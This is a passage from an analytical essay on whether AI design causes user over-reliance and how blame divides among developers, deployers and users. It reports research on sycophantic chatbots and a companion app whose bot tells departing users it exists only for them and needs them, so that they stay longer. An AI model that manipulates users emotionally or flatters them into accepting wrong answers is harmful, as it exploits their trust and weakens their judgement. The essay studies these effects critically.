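When the system was wrong, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up about a third of their correct answers. Chanda and colleagues argue that even these physicians did not show automation bias, because indiscriminate deference would have led them to give up nearly all of those answers. That sets the bar for automation bias too high, because a tendency can influence some decisions without controlling all of them. An experiment that randomly added or removed the system's citations could fill the first cell and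 might change the verdict.

The evidence is almost the reverse for the companion app. People stayed for an average of 42 seconds when the chatbot answered their goodbye by saying it existed only for them and needed them, compared with 16 seconds after a polite farewell. The design clearly had an effect, but staying longer is not in itself over-reliance. De Freitas and colleagues tested five tactics, but these differ in kind rather than strength, which leaves that cell empty.

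The companion app's makers have the weakest defence against being held responsible. They could run a simple A/B test of two farewells, the wellness app Flourish did without manipulative ones, and longer conversations can bring in more money. A company may therefore be more open to criticism for a feature with no proven effect on over-reliance than for one that probably makes people believe more errors. Only the warm chatbot case has evidence of both misplaced agreement and a design effect, and that evidence comes from 199 people.

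### Four objections

The claim that people accept more wrong answers from one version of a chatbot than from another is true or false even if neither version is neutral. This answers the most basic objection, that no design is neutral and so there is nothing to measure a chatbot against. The objection does show that an evaluator has to name the reference design. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar problem for the algorithms that choose posts on social media, where having no such algorithm could mean posts in random order, posts in order of time, a competitor's algorithm or no platform at all.

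Companies can also say that users prefer warm and agreeable chatbots. This preference does not change what caused the reliance, but it may justify keeping the feature. People can like a chatbot and still wish they used it differently, though. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about such second-order wishes directly, for instance how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. An evaluator could similarly ask chatbot users in advance which kinds of answers they would want to check, then see whether they check them.

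The method has weaknesses. Companies may not want to hear the answers, and depending on a chatbot may itself lead people to approve of their dependence. Asking people before they become dependent avoids the second problem but relies on them to predict what they will want. A company would have a strong defence if users said in advance that they wanted a feature and still approved of it after learning how it affected their judgement.

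Even if these features harm only vulnerable users, the design is still a cause, because those users would have done better with the alternative. The harm may also extend beyond them. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the effects of sycophancy were not concentrated among people with weak social networks. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) criticises institutions that encourage attachment through design and then treat it as a problem with the user, which it calls "engineering the conditions and then diagnosing the consequences". That criticism is fair only if a comparison shows that the design produced the attachment.

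The objection does affect which remedy to choose. If a warm manner helps most people and harms a few, changing it for everyone may do more harm than good. It might be better to offer a plainer version to the people at risk, if the company can identify them without intrusive monitoring.

Finally, a developer may say that the behaviour emerged from training and nobody designed it. Hilbert answers that someone always chooses what a machine learning system optimises for, and that people also choose its data, safeguards and where to deploy it. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the die's shape, and therefore the odds, but not the result of any roll. On this view, developers can be responsible for a foreseeable category of harm even if nobody intended the particular sentence that caused it.

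This answers the claim that there was no human decision to examine. It doesn't show that the decision was bad, since every model output, harmless or not, can be traced to human choices in this way. Hilbert accounts for this by grading responsibility according to what each party knew or should have known. A developer who trained on users' approval before anyone had linked it to sycophancy is less to blame than one who did so afterwards, even if the resulting reliance is equally large.

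### What users and deploying organisations control

The strongest argument against attributing over-reliance to a system's design is that providers control only some of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier point to workload and staff training, and to measures that courts and other institutions use against bias, such as slowing down decisions, simplifying tasks and testing people's susceptibility before giving them a role. Deployers can adopt these measures whatever the interface looks like. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that junior and non-specialist staff accept more wrong outputs, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. A hospital that leaves its newest doctors alone with a diagnostic system at night therefore makes errors more likely.

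One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, accepted that developers have "primary" responsibility in some sense but expected the firms that buy their models to ignore even effective ways of reducing over-reliance. If the firms do ignore them, the respondent wrote, "it will be their responsibility". This is one person's opinion, but an assessment that looks only at the developer would miss what those firms do.

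Users also pick the product, decide what to ask and can check the answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. But an ordinary user can't compare versions of a chatbot or see how a company trained it, and may not know which answers need checking.

People's intuitions are an unreliable guide to dividing blame. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people view manipulative chatbot behaviour, 13 participants blamed the model for hiding its reasoning, 11 blamed the company and two blamed the user. When the chatbot flattered someone excessively, six held the user responsible, one of them because users "just blindly trust" it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that some of the confusion arises because systems that seem like collaborators encourage people to defer to their "judgments".

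Blaming the model is impractical because software cannot pay compensation or change its own design. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI. In two scenarios where the organisation deploying the system had contributed to the harm, 37% to 40% of responses assigned some fault to the AI system. In a second phase, part of that fault shifted to the victim or the user, even after the researchers accounted for proportional redistribution. An evaluator who writes that "the AI" misled someone may therefore shift blame onto that person. It is better to name the company that trained the model or wrote its instructions.

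Hilbert proposes holding developers responsible for a system's basic tendencies and known failures, deployers for the setting, audience and safeguards, and users for their instructions and for heeding warnings. Where their contributions can't be separated, the parties could be jointly liable. He also suggests a model from US environmental law, under which each contributor to pollution pays a share of the cleanup and bears the burden of proving that its share should be smaller. Such rules are useful because, when causes interact, there is no single correct way to divide the effect among them, so experiments can't determine each party's share.

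One party's failure does not excuse another's. If a hospital overloads its doctors and the AI provider's display hides the system's uncertainty, each is responsible for the errors it could have prevented, even if the other could have prevented them too.
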